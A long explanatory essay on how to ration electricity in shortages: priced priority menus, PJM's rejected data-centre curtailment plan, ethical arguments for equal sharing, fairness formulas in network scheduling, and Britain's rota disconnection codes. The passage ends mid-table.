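Suppose the town's power company expects five hours of shortage over the winter. In four of them the town will have 50 of the 100 megawatts it wants, and in the fifth only 25. As before, an hour without power costs homes $5,000 per megawatt, the data centre $10,000, and the hospital, waterworks and phones $50,000. The company does not know these figures. It offers three levels of priority. The table shows the price of each level plus the losses a user would still suffer from outages.

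| Level (invented example; cost per megawatt per winter) | Hours without power | Price | Total cost to homes | Total cost to data centre | Total cost to hospital, water and phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Standard | 1 | $28,000 | $33,000 | $38,000 | $78,000 |
| Premium | 0 | $58,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 |

Homes do best with Basic, the data centre with Standard, and the hospital, waterworks and phones with Premium. The operator cuts off the homes in the four milder hours, and both the homes and the data centre in the worst hour. The data centre would waste $20,000 per megawatt if it bought Premium to look important, and would end up $12,000 worse off if it bought Basic to save money.

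Chao and Wilson show that users sort themselves efficiently when each level costs what the same service would cost, on average, in a spot market, where the price moves with supply from hour to hour. With 50 megawatts available, the spot price would have to be high enough to deter the homes but not the data centre, say $7,000. Four such hours come to $28,000, the price of Standard. In the worst hour the price would have to deter the data centre too, say $30,000. Adding that to the $28,000 gives the price of Premium, $58,000. The company does not need exact figures. If it charged so little for Standard that the homes bought it too, users would sign up for 75 megawatts of Standard when only 25 are left after the Premium users have theirs, and the company could raise the price the next winter.

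If the operator cut users at random instead, each megawatt would be off for 2.75 hours on average and the town would lose about $4.8 million, compared with $1.5 million under the menu. But the menu leaves the homes without power for five hours instead of 2.75. Chao and Wilson propose refunding the extra revenue to customers equally, and they show that priority service then leaves nobody worse off than random cuts would. In the town the extra revenue is $2.15 million, or $21,500 for each of the 100 megawatts. After the refund the homes lose a net $3,500 per megawatt, compared with $13,750 under random cuts, and every other user gains too. If the company keeps the money, only the hospital, the waterworks and the phones gain.

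The meaning of "equally" also matters. If every customer got a refund of the same size, nearly all the money would go to the thousands of households, and the data centre would be worse off than under random cuts.

### When the menu works

Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that selling priority can achieve most of the gains of a spot market if customers' preferences are stable. But a clinic may have no patients who depend on electricity when it chooses its priority level in October, and several in January. A spot market would let the clinic bid more in January, while a priority contract would keep it at the level it chose in October unless the contract allows a change.

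The operator also has to be able to disconnect one customer without cutting off its neighbours, which many networks cannot do. Customers have to know roughly how many hours they are likely to lose, and a household that accepted five hours has no remedy if an unusually harsh winter brings fifty. The losses have to fall on the user who makes the choice, and what a user will pay has to be an acceptable measure of what the power is worth. The main objections concern these last two conditions.

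Chao and Wilson found that a short menu of several classes captures most of the benefit. They also describe an insurance version, in which customers buy compensation for outages. Customers who want larger payouts pay larger premiums, and the operator has a financial reason to cut those with the smallest payouts first.

### Interruptible contracts and PJM's plan

Power companies already let some customers choose their priority in a simple way. Under an interruptible contract, a large customer lets the operator cut its supply in return for a lower price or, increasingly, an earlier connection. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, report that such tariffs typically cap interruptions at 180 to 720 hours a year. A workable contract also specifies how deep each cut can go, how long it can last, how quickly it can start and how soon another can follow. Historically, though,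 most large customers have been offered only firm service, which the operator plans to supply at all times.

Data centres have made the question urgent. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In its July 2026 auction, which pays power stations to be available in 2028/29, it bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needs for reliability, even though the price reached its cap. On 13 August PJM asked FERC to approve a plan for new sites that want 50 megawatts or more. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that a new site would get ordinary service if it brought its own generation or otherwise secured a supply. The rest would connect on condition that, from June 2027, PJM could cut their power first in a shortage. Existing data centres would keep their current priority.

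The plan let data centres choose between two levels of reliability, and the price of the better one was the cost of finding new supply. Unlike Chao and Wilson's menu, it would have had PJM cut power to the new sites before calling on its demand-response programmes, which pay other customers to use less. A factory willing to stop for a modest payment could therefore have kept running while a data centre with far more to lose was cut off. The data centres would all have received compensation at the same rate, half of one that PJM already uses in its demand-response programmes, so PJM could not have used the payments to tell which sites would suffer most.

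PJM put newcomers first in line for cuts based more on who causes the shortage than on who values the power. Its board expects about 70 gigawatts of demand from new large users by 2038. PJM also planned to stop buying capacity for the sites it could cut, starting with the 2029/30 auction, so that other customers would not pay for it. This is a reasonable way to share costs, but it does not direct power to the users who value it most.

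### Why FERC rejected it

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. Its central reason, quoted by Gayed (2026) in the investors' newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, was that most of the large users are retail customers and PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". American law leaves retail service to the states, while FERC oversees the wholesale market that PJM runs. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission also found that the plan appeared discriminatory. The commission accepted the 50-megawatt definition of a large user and a registry of such sites. PJM may file again.

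The order therefore decided who may write the rule, but not whether it is fair to sell priority. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the question now lies largely with the states. Texas had already passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, which Khanal and colleagues note requires large users to install equipment for remote disconnection and to cut back in grid emergencies. Users must comply and cannot pay for a higher level of priority.

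The charge of discrimination against PJM's design has merit, because two data centres doing identical work on neighbouring plots would have had different priority if one had opened earlier. A menu open to every large user would avoid this, although the older site would have to pay for reliability it now gets automatically.

FERC has been more receptive when the customer chooses. In a case about data centres built beside power stations, it told PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service, some firm and some not (FERC, 2026). One is an interim service that PJM can interrupt until it has finished the network upgrades the customer needs. According to the National Law Review, the new options are for customers "willing and able" to limit what they draw from the grid under certain conditions. In June 2026 FERC also ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform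 their rules for large users, citing concerns that the operators were not integrating these users efficiently (FERC, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to act, Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power stations together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. A joint review might shorten the shortage by matching new demand with new supply, but it would not determine who goes without power in the meantime.

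New supply is slow to arrive, even for customers that can afford it. Three days before FERC's decision, Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts of additional output from existing nuclear stations, and Gayed reports that the last of it will come online by the end of 2032.

### How much work a data centre can pause

A data centre that buys the cheaper level needs to know what an interruption will cost it. Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, put the rental price of one common AI chip at the equivalent of $4,300 to $7,100 per megawatt-hour, while the electricity costs about $85. Pausing a chip to save power is therefore expensive unless the lost work can be made up later.

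Mishra and colleagues simulated a year at a data centre with a peak demand of 100 megawatts. On average it drew 52 megawatts for work that users were waiting for, which the simulation never interrupted, and 14 for flexible work such as training AI models. The grid operator limited the site's supply on summer weekday afternoons and about twice a week without warning. Without breaking its promises to customers, the site could cut its demand by 7.1 megawatts (about 11 percent of its average) for half an hour, or by 5.2 megawatts (about 8 percent) for four hours. Recovery took longer than the cuts, because chips already running at 80 percent of full power have little room to speed up. The site would therefore be able to cut less if a second shortage came soon after the first.

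Other tests have found more flexibility. Khanal and colleagues cite field experiments in which data centres cut their power use by 10 to 40 percent for hours, responding to emergency instructions within tens of seconds while protecting high-priority jobs. In another, engineers moved part of a live AI service from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak, and users saw almost no extra delay. The share of work that can wait or move varies from site to site, which is a reason to let each site choose its level.

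The simulation also compared three ways of dividing power cuts among jobs, each of which shed 2,380 megawatt-hours in total. Cutting every job by the same fraction of its range cost $10.28 million over the year in lost work and penalties for late jobs. Cutting by priority tier, starting with the jobs whose customers paid least, cost $7.20 million. A third method, which compared what each job would lose from the next bit of power taken away, cost $6.32 million, 12 percent less than the tiers.

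The third method did best because jobs respond differently to losing power. Suppose two jobs each draw 1 megawatt. One is worth $1,500 an hour and depends on computation, so halving its power slows it by about 43 percent and costs $638 an hour. The other is worth $3,000 an hour but spends much of its time waiting for data, so the same cut slows it by only about 19 percent and costs $563 an hour. A tier system would cut the first job's power, and the data centre would lose more money.

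Three tiers captured 78 percent of the saving that the finer method achieved over equal cuts, which agrees with the claim that a few classes are enough. But the simulation defined each job's value as what a customer would pay for it, using assumed prices modelled on cloud services, where customers pay less for work that the provider may interrupt.

On-site supply made a bigger difference than any of these methods. With a 5-megawatt generator and a small battery, the jobs lost only 218 megawatt-hours and the annual cost fell by about 90 percent, not counting the purchase of the equipment. Most data centres already have backup generators. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the US Department of Energy issued emergency orders that let grid operators in Texas, the Carolinas and PJM's territory call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. An interruptible contract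 would use the same generators, but under these orders the government set the terms and the owners had not chosen them.

Khanal and colleagues modelled the whole PJM grid with 30 percent of data-centre demand firm, 50 percent able to move to another time or place, and 20 percent interruptible. They credit Chao and Wilson's principle as the basis for giving each class its own terms. In the model, this mix lowered total costs by 0.8 percent in 2028 and 6.0 percent, or $3.6 billion a year, in 2038, compared with treating all the demand as firm. It also avoided 44 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations.

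Those savings leave out the cost of interruptions to the data centres, which the model sets at zero. The model interrupts 6.55 million megawatt-hours in 2038. At the average cost in Mishra and colleagues' simulation, roughly $2,700 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $17 billion, nearly five times the saving. But most of the benefit comes from a few critical hours. Interrupting 14 gigawatts in only the ten tightest hours would cost about $370 million at the same rate, and running generators instead would cost less. Interruptible service looks worthwhile as insurance against rare shortages, but not as a routine way to save energy.

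Outsiders may also be harmed. In the model, with fewer new gas-fired power stations, PJM burns more coal and its carbon emissions in 2038 rise by 33 percent. A data centre choosing its priority from a menu would have no reason to consider those emissions.

### The objection from wealth

Willingness to pay depends on how much money a person has as well as on need. Suppose one household in the invented town has a heated pool and draws 10 kilowatts. It can keep its power on in four of the five shortage hours by paying $280 for Standard. Another household draws 2 kilowatts, depends on an electric breathing machine and has no money to spare, so it takes Basic. During those four hours the breathing machine stops while the pool is still heated, even though the menu has sorted the two households as designed.

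Defenders can point out that small users need very little. Premium would cost the second household $116 for the winter, or $73 after the refund. A public health service could pay this, and voters could see the subsidy in a budget, unlike a weight inside a scheduler. The wealthier household's payments would also help fund the refunds.

This is a good reply where the company can switch each home separately. Where it can cut off only whole streets, the household with the breathing machine cannot buy Premium for itself alone, even if someone else pays. Someone also has to find the household. If it never answers the company's letter, it gets the default level, which the company chooses. Hidden value judgments can therefore return even when the company has set no weights.

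### When a critical service buys too little

The waterworks will buy only as much reliability as serves its own interests. Suppose that an hour without power costs it $6,000 per megawatt in lost sales and repairs, and that the other $44,000 of harm falls on the hospital, the fire brigade and people without water. Basic would cost the company $30,000 per megawatt over the winter, Standard $34,000 and Premium $58,000. It would choose Basic, and its pumps would be in the first group to lose power. That choice would honestly reflect the company's own losses but leave out the harm to everyone else.

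Economists' standard remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it causes. A penalty of $44,000 per megawatt for each hour without pumping would raise the company's own loss to $50,000, so it would buy Premium. Alternatively, the government could require safety-critical services to hold the top level. An official would then have to estimate the harm or write a list, and the menu was supposed to remove both tasks. However, the official would have to do this only for services on which others depend, and could let shops, factories and most computing choose for themselves. This combined system is easier to defend than a menu for everyone.

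### The data centre that runs the ambulance software

Large data centres are rich, well informed and easy to disconnect separately, so they seem well suited to choosing from a menu of priority levels. But a grid operator can measure only how much power a site draws, not whether it is training a chatbot or running the dispatch software for the town's ambulances. PJM's threshold of 50 megawatts would not have distinguished between these uses either.

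Supporters reply that the operator does not need to know, because it sets a limit and the data centre's managers decide what to pause. In Mishra and colleagues' simulation, the managers always leave alone the services that users are waiting for, and an emergency service can pay its cloud company for that treatment. The managers also have a commercial reason to protect their most valuable customers.

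The protection weakens in a deep shortage. On one simulated morning, the limit was so low that the data centre exceeded it for two hours even with every flexible job at its minimum. An operator with a remote switch could then disconnect the site, leaving the dispatch software dependent on the backup generators. The software could also get low priority within the data centre if the city had bought the cheapest class of computing without realising what that meant. A city that wants reliable dispatch therefore has to check both its own contract with the cloud company and the cloud company's contract with the grid, to which the city is not a party.

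## The view that the shortage should be shared equally

Under a priced menu of service levels, one household can keep its pool warm while a poorer one loses its power. An alternative is to have everyone bear an equal share of the shortage. Officials then don't have to rank users, and users gain nothing by lobbying, paying or exaggerating their needs. The moral case for equal sharing starts from doubt that sparing many people can justify the harm to a few.

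### Whether the numbers settle whom to save

Suppose six strangers are in danger, five in one place and one in another, and a rescuer can reach only one of the places in time. Most people think the rescuer should go to the five. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the rescuer has a duty to do so in a 1977 essay, "Should the Numbers Count?", and suggested tossing a coin, which gives each of the six a 50 percent chance. *Save the Five*, a later reply, quotes Taurek's challenge to anyone who objects: "Who among them could complain that I have done wrong?" The philosopher Bradley bases the coin toss on the principle that each person should get the greatest chance of survival that all the others can have too.

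Taurek's central argument is that every loss is a loss to somebody. Each of the five stands to lose one life, and so does the sixth person. Nobody stands to lose five lives, so the five deaths would not be five times as bad for anyone. On this reasoning, a network company cannot justify a blackout to villagers by pointing out that the suburb it spared has more people, because each villager loses as much as each suburban resident would have.

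In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answered that losses in different lives do add up. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with fifty headaches, although none of the fifty feels all of it. On this view, equal concern for each person is a reason to save the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Parfit grants that a coin toss has some value, since it gives the sixth person a chance, but thinks the extra lives outweigh it.

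*Save the Five* reaches the same conclusion without adding up losses. Suppose somebody rolled a die yesterday to decide which of the six would be alone, and the rescuer does not know the result. Person 1 has a five-in-six chance of survival if the rescuer goes to the five, and a one-in-six chance if the rescuer goes to the one. The same is true of everybody else, so a rescuer who wants to improve each person's chances goes to the five. Learning the name of the person who is alone seems too trivial to change this. Taurek partly agreed. He accepted that people who buy a rescue boat together could decide beforehand that it should save the greater number, since none of them knows where they will be.

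The argument counts against equal sharing when the danger falls on people at random, but on a power grid it often does not. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, the scheduler that ignored location put all the cuts on three connection points, largely because of the layout of the network. People at the end of a long line can therefore foresee that a rule that minimizes total loss will cut their power in one shortage after another, so they have no reason to agree to it in advance. Equal sharing is easiest to defend where the same people would otherwise bear the loss every time.

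Even then, the people who lose out could be charged less instead. Taurek imagined five people asking a sixth, David, to help pay for a rescue service that would always save the five first. That would be unfair, so Taurek proposed tossing a coin. Parfit proposed that the five pay David's share. A network company could likewise keep cutting off the village and charge the villagers less. This is a good answer if the villagers lose the contents of their freezers, but a lower bill does not make up for a death.

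### Claims, lotteries and turns

The philosopher John Broome has given equal sharing a more exact basis. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person, and he holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the rule with a debtor who owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so each friend should get half of what they are owed, 10 for one and 30 for the other.

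Some goods cannot be divided like this. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that when two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, a lottery is only second best, because the outcome is unequal even though both people had the same chance. Giving the good to nobody would be perfectly fair, because fairness in Broome's sense only compares how people are treated relative to one another. By the same logic, a debtor who has 40, pays two creditors 5 and 15, and throws away the rest is as fair as one who pays them 10 and 30.

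Broome can accept this odd result because fairness is only one of the things that matter, and the benefit of handing out a good can outweigh it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between the five and the one in the rescue case, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing one because this does more good.

Wintein and Heilmann object that throwing away the money is itself unfair to the friends, who are owed it. They think the debtor should first satisfy the claims as fully as possible, then keep the shares as close to proportional as that allows. A grid operator who followed this rule could never cut power just to make the losses more equal.

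Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, prefers lotteries to auctions for equal claims because lotteries exclude unjust influences, such as the wealth that decides who gets the top level on a priced menu. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, replies that claims are hardly ever exactly equal, since one patient usually has a greater need or a better prospect of recovery. A lottery that gives better odds to stronger claims still requires someone to compare patients to set the odds.

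Fumagalli's reply is convincing for hospital patients, but a network company usually cannot tell which of two ordinary streets has the stronger claim, so treating them equally is reasonable. A lottery between a hospital and a car park, however, would ignore a difference the company does know about.

For electricity, rotating the cuts can be better than a lottery because it can give people with equal claims equal hours of supply as well as equal chances. This works only if the shortage lasts long enough, or recurs often enough, for everyone to have a turn.

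### Choosing a point between the total and the minimum

In radio, schedulers can split capacity finely, and the difficulty is that equal amounts of it do not give equal service. Mo and Walrand published a formula in 2000, for congestion on computer networks, that lets a designer choose how far to favour the worst-served user by setting one number, α (alpha). If user i gets speed xᵢ, the scheduler makes this sum as large as possible:

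U(x₁) + U(x₂) + … + U(xₙ)

where U(x) = x^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α), or the natural logarithm of x when α is 1. A small increase for a user who already has speed x adds 1 ÷ x^α to the sum for each extra megabit per second. When α is 0, every megabit counts the same, so the scheduler maximises the total. When α is 2, a user with half the speed of another counts four times as much. When α is 10, that user counts 1,024 times as much, and the scheduler attends almost only to whoever is slowest.

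Suppose a base station has 10 units of capacity to divide between two users. A phone near the mast gets 1 megabit per second from each unit. An ambulance at the edge of the cell, where the signal is weak, gets 0.25.

| α (invented example; speeds in megabits per second) | Phone | Ambulance | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greatest total) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 15% |
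| 1 (proportional fairness) | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | 50% |
| No upper limit (greatest minimum) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 60% |

The price of fairness is the share of the greatest possible total that a fair allocation loses. Equal speeds reduce the total from 10 to 4, so the price of fairness is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 percent.

Engineers call the setting α = 1 proportional fairness. In the example it gives each user 5 units. Another unit would raise the phone's speed by 1, and each megabit counts 1 ÷ 5, so the gain is 0.2. The same unit would raise the ambulance's speed by 0.25, and each megabit counts 1 ÷ 1.25, so the gain is also 0.2. Moving units between them would therefore bring no gain. For any positive α, the phone ends up 4^(1 ÷ α) times as fast as the ambulance, where 4 is the ratio of their signals.

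Both α = 1 and the last row could be called equal sharing, since α = 1 gives every user the same capacity and the last row gives every user the same speed. Someone who thinks the ambulance should not get a slower connection because it is far from the mast would choose equal speeds. Someone who thinks users at the edge should not take four times as much capacity as others would choose equal capacity.

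Designers may also raise α for different reasons. One may be concerned for the worst-served user. Another may want only the greatest total usefulness and raise α because the first megabit is usually more useful to a person than the tenth. Two people can therefore agree on α = 1 and disagree about whether choosing it means giving up any total usefulness for fairness.

The price of fairness has the same problem, because it counts a megabit of football the same as a megabit of a patient's heart trace. If the trace needs 1 megabit per second to be of any use, the greatest total in the table includes nothing of medical value. Guaranteeing the ambulance that rate would then do better than any setting in the table. The ambulance would get 4 units, the phone would get the other 6, and the price of fairness would be 30 percent. An α of about 0.77 would give the same split here, but not if the number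 of users or their signals changed.

Equal treatment also does little for the ambulance in a crowd. With nine phones near the mast, proportional fairness gives everyone one unit, which leaves the ambulance with 0.25 megabits per second. Equal speeds give all ten users 0.77, which is still below the 1 megabit per second that the trace needs. The formula favours users with weak connections, whether or not they are critical. If the ambulance were near the mast and one of the phones were at the edge, a high α would take capacity from the ambulance to speed up the phone.

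A designer can add weights to the formula. Under proportional fairness, a weight of 6 for the ambulance and 1 for each of the nine phones gives the ambulance 4 of the 10 units, exactly enough. If ten more phones arrive, its share falls to 2.4 units and the heart trace fails again, which a guaranteed minimum of 4 units would prevent.

### Sharing losses on a damaged grid

Weights are also the usual way to bring fairness into load shedding. Sundar and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether they make the losses fairer. They took a standard test network with 14 connection points and ten loads (places that draw power), broke five lines at random, and kept the 9,765 cases in which some load had to lose power. For each case they found the smallest total cut, first with all loads weighted equally and then with a weight of 2 on two of them.

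The weights helped the two favoured loads, whose share of the total loss fell on average from 15.8 to 9.8 percent. But the losses mostly moved to two other loads, and the overall distribution hardly changed.

Sundar and colleagues measured this with Jain's index, which is the square of the total loss divided by the product of the number of loads and the sum of the squared losses. For ten loads, it ranges from 0.1, when one load bears the whole loss, to 1, when all loads lose the same amount. The average rose from 0.23 to 0.24, which means the losses were about as concentrated as if 2.4 loads had shared them equally, up from 2.3. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, also barely changed.

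They then tried two ways to make the losses more even. In one, the scheduler minimizes the sum of the losses' squares, cubes or higher powers instead of the sum of the losses themselves, so that one large loss counts for more than several small ones. This spread the losses, but not reliably, since a higher power sometimes gave a less even result. In the worst cases, the total cut also grew by 102 times the minimum for cubes and by 7,280 times for tenth powers.

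The largest of these figures cannot come from true solutions. Suppose the smallest possible total cut is 10 megawatts. No single load can then lose more than 10 megawatts under any of these objectives, because that loss alone would score worse than the plan with the smallest total. Ten loads can therefore lose at most 100 megawatts in total, an increase of nine times the minimum. The software probably stopped before it found the best solution, since tenth powers of small losses are almost zero and hard to tell apart. Raising losses to a power may therefore work better than the study suggests.

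The other method, which Sundar and colleagues prefer, keeps the smallest total as the objective and adds a limit on unevenness that they call ε-fairness (epsilon-fairness). For n loads, the losses have to satisfy

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + … + dₙ

The designer sets ε between 0 and 1. If one load bears a total cut of 30 megawatts alone, the square root of the sum of the squared cuts and the sum of the cuts are both 30, and the condition holds only for ε = 0. If ten loads lose 3 megawatts each, the sum is √10 times the square root, and the condition holds even for ε = 1.

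They prove that a higher ε forces a more even distribution and never reduces the total cut. In the worst case, the total rose by 24 percent at ε = 0.1, by 142 percent at 0.5 and by 402 percent at 0.9. These percentages compare the extra cut with the smallest possible cut, so they look larger than a price of fairness based on the power still delivered. If fairness raised the invented town's cut from 30 megawatts to 33, the increase would be 10 percent by the Los Alamos measure, but the town would lose only 4 percent of the power it was still getting.

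Up to ε = 0.5, the scheduler found a solution for every case of damage. At 0.8 it failed in 1,443 cases, and at 1 it succeeded in only 634. Exact equality is often impossible, since a load cannot lose more than it uses. If the town's five users had to share the 30-megawatt shortage equally, each would lose 6, but the phone masts and call centre use only 5.

A scheduler can combine priorities with even sharing up to a point. At ε = 0.8 with the same weights as before, the two favoured loads bore 4.7 percent of the losses, compared with 17 percent without weights. With ten loads, that setting requires the losses to be about as even as if 7.5 loads shared them equally, so the scheduler can still spare two. At ε = 0.9 the equivalent number rises to 8.7, and the scheduler can no longer spare two loads completely.

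The limit, like Broome's theory, has a serious defect. It can favor taking from some people without helping anyone. Suppose a storm cuts off a village that uses 10 megawatts, while power is plentiful everywhere else. No scheduler can help the village until crews repair the line. At ε = 0.5, however, the losses are too uneven, and the smallest additional cut that satisfies the limit is about 1.4 megawatts from each of the other nine loads. Those cuts total 12.6 megawatts and give the village nothing. Some of the study's large increases may come from cases like this. Mo and Walrand's formula avoids the problem because, at any fixed α, the sum rises when somebody gains and nobody loses, so the scheduler never reduces one user's share unless another gains.

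### Britain's rota

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) aims to distribute power equally as far as practicable. Under the code, 18 load blocks take turns losing power. Each block is a group of circuits that carries about 5 percent of a network company's demand, so the blocks carry about 90 percent together. Up to 10 percent is left for sites on the protected list. Customers can find their block's letter on their electricity bills.

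For a shortage at the morning or evening peak, the companies cut the blocks in alphabetical order, for nominally three hours each. If two blocks have to be off for one period every evening, each block is cut every ninth evening. If an emergency ends after block K, the cuts in the next emergency start with block L, even if it comes much later.

The sequence makes the burden equal in the long run, but shortages this severe may be too rare for that to happen. If one evening's cuts affect blocks A and B and no others follow for twenty years, the customers in those blocks bear the whole shortage. Drawing the starting letter at random would be fairer in Broome's sense, because everyone would have the same chance of being cut. Alphabetical order, however, lets people in block A know they are first and prepare.

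A site qualifies for the protected list only if it provides a service in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Reason for protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its loss would disrupt the energy system or worsen the shortage | Power stations, gas terminals and compressors |
| 1 | Its loss would soon put lives at risk | Hospitals with emergency departments or intensive care |
| 2 | Its loss would seriously harm public health, essential services or security | Ambulance control centres, water treatment, prisons, large care homes |
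| 3 | Repeated cuts would cost at least 10 percent of the value of the site's fixed assets, or take it over 12 hours to recover from | Steel, glass and paper works |

A site seeking protection from power cuts normally has to show that it cannot install standby generation or cannot run its essential services on it. It also needs its own supply line, or a connection that keeps the power on for few unprotected neighbours. Otherwise the electricity company tells it to pay for a separate line or a generator, though the energy ministry can make an exception. Hospitals and other Tier 1 and 2 sites need a government department to sponsor them. Companies check every two years that each site still qualifies. During cuts, protected sites must use only as much power as the critical service needs.

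If there is not enough power even for the protected sites, the code no longer requires equal sharing. Network companies may use their discretion, with priority for preserving life and preventing disasters.

The code requires government emergency powers, so it is too slow for same-day shortages. For those, operators had only tools that cut the same groups of customers each time. On 30 July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), approved an additional tool, the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, which came into force on 13 August. It uses the same 18 blocks but rotates cuts among only 14 of them, which make up about 70 percent of demand. The other four are reserved for sudden emergencies, when there is no time to reconfigure the network.

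| Tool | Warning needed | Who loses power | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cuts | Little or none | Four reserved blocks, up to 20 percent of demand | No |
| Rotation protocol | At least 8 hours | 14 blocks in turn | No |
| Emergency code | About a day | 18 blocks in turn | Yes |

When NESO activates the protocol, network companies must prepare eight blocks for disconnection within eight hours and all 14 within 24 hours, or as soon as they reasonably can. Ofgem approved the protocol because rotation spreads the cuts more fairly than the older tools. Only a summary of the protocol is public.

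The protocol does not treat all customers alike. People in the four reserved blocks stay out of the rota, but they are the first to lose power without notice. Unless the companies change the letters from time to time, these customers will still face the problem the protocol was meant to solve. Ofgem also left open how the rota interacts with the automatic frequency relays. The older emergency cuts affected different areas from the relays, but the new blocks overlap with them. Some customers could therefore face both, and a circuit that the rota has already switched off cannot reduce demand further when the relays open. Ofgem expects the four reserved blocks to make this less likely.

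### Patients who depend on equipment at home

Private homes are not on the protected list. *Rota Load Disconnections*, a customer page from the network company National Grid, confirms that this applies even to households on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who need extra help. A steelworks can therefore be exempt from the cuts to save its furnaces, but the home of a patient on a ventilator cannot. The page advises people who depend on powered medical equipment to speak to their healthcare provider and make a plan.

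The best defence of this rule is practical. Power companies cut whole circuits, so exempting one home usually means exempting its neighbours. Suppose one home in 500 has vital equipment and each circuit serves 1,000 homes. If these homes are spread at random, about 86 percent of circuits include at least one. Exempting all of those circuits would leave the other 14 percent to bear the entire shortage. In a serious shortage, cutting off those circuits would not save nearly enough power, and it would be very hard on the people they serve.

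This justifies keeping patients' circuits in the rota, but it does not make equal turns fair to the patients. On Broome's account, somebody who may die without power has a much stronger claim than a neighbour who will miss a television programme, so cutting both off for three hours treats unequal claims as equal. The defence also assumes that patients can manage for the length of a cut. The four-hour batteries in the earlier example would last through a three-hour cut, but not through one that overran by more than an hour.

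The government's own timetable does not guarantee that. At high levels of disconnection, switching the blocks can delay the return of power by up to an hour. The code also has a fixed weekly plan for shortages that last all day. Under this plan, when seven blocks have to be off at a time, block K is off on Monday for two three-hour periods in a row, from 15:30 to 21:30. A patient with a four-hour battery would be without power for the last two hours.

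A better timetable could prevent this, because when seven of the 18 blocks are off, the other 11 can take the next turn. NESO can change the plan during an emergency if the energy ministry agrees. Limiting each cut to three hours would protect patients without exempting any circuit, and would change only the order of other customers' turns. For patients whose batteries last less than three hours, health services could supply larger ones or arrange a bed elsewhere, using the published rota to see when these are needed.

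### When sharing leaves everyone worse off

A stronger objection to equal sharing than the occasional wasteful cut is that many services need a minimum amount of power or capacity to work at all. Suppose twenty people in a mobile cell want to make calls, each call needs one unit of capacity, and the mast has ten. If the scheduler gives everyone half a unit, nobody can talk. Allowing ten calls at a time, with the callers chosen by lot or in turn, would be better for all twenty. Britain's rota avoids this problem for pumps and other machinery because it leaves customers with either full power or none.

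Taking turns can increase the total loss when services take a long time to restart. Suppose two factories each need 12 hours to recover from any power cut, and one of them has to be off at all times during a six-hour shortage. If each is off for 3 hours, each loses 15 hours of production, including recovery. If one factory takes the whole cut, it loses 18 hours and the other loses nothing. Choosing that factory by coin toss would give each an expected loss of 9 hours, so both would prefer the coin toss to sharing the cut.

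The loser would still be 18 hours behind, but the factories could agree beforehand that the winner will pay for half of the lost production. Each would then bear the cost of 9 hours instead of 15. This applies Parfit's answer to David in a commercial setting, and it keeps the burden equal by sharing the cost instead of the power cut. It works only if money can make up for the loss and someone can make the winner pay. Home patients cannot make such a bargain, so the length of each cut matters more for them than equal turns.

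## Can the harms be measured on one scale?

Money can make up for a factory's lost production but not for a patient's death, and supporters of the four views disagree about how a scheduler should weigh one kind of loss against the other. A planner who wants to do the most good needs a common unit to add together deaths, illness, spoiled stock and evenings without light. Supporters of the other three views claim to need less. Those who favor ranking want only an order, those who favor priced priority leave the comparison to each user, and those who favor equal turns hope not to compare users at all.

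### Putting a price on lost power

The usual unit is the value of lost load, which economists estimate in three ways. The quickest is to divide the value of what a business produces by the electricity it uses. By this method, a factory that uses 100 megawatt-hours to make £1 million of output loses £10,000 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't get. This overstates the loss if the factory catches up the next day, and it doesn't work for homes, which sell no output. Economists can also look at what people pay for generators or accept for a contract that allows power cuts, but that misses anyone who can't afford a generator. The third way is to use surveys, which official figures mostly rely on.

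The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) describes one such survey, which 3,600 households and 2,323 businesses answered in September and October 2024. Each household imagined two unexpected one-hour power cuts a year, on winter weekdays outside peak hours, and said whether it would pay a given sum, between A$2 and A$11 a month, to avoid both. The regulator doubled the sum after a yes, halved it after a no, and then asked for the most the household would pay. In a second set of questions, people chose between cuts that differed in length, season and extent, some of which came with a bill discount. The regulator combined the answers into a value and divided it by the electricity the household would have used. Very large businesses estimated their own costs from power cuts.

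| Users | 2019 value, in 2024 prices (A$ per kilowatt-hour) | 2024 value |
|---|---|---|
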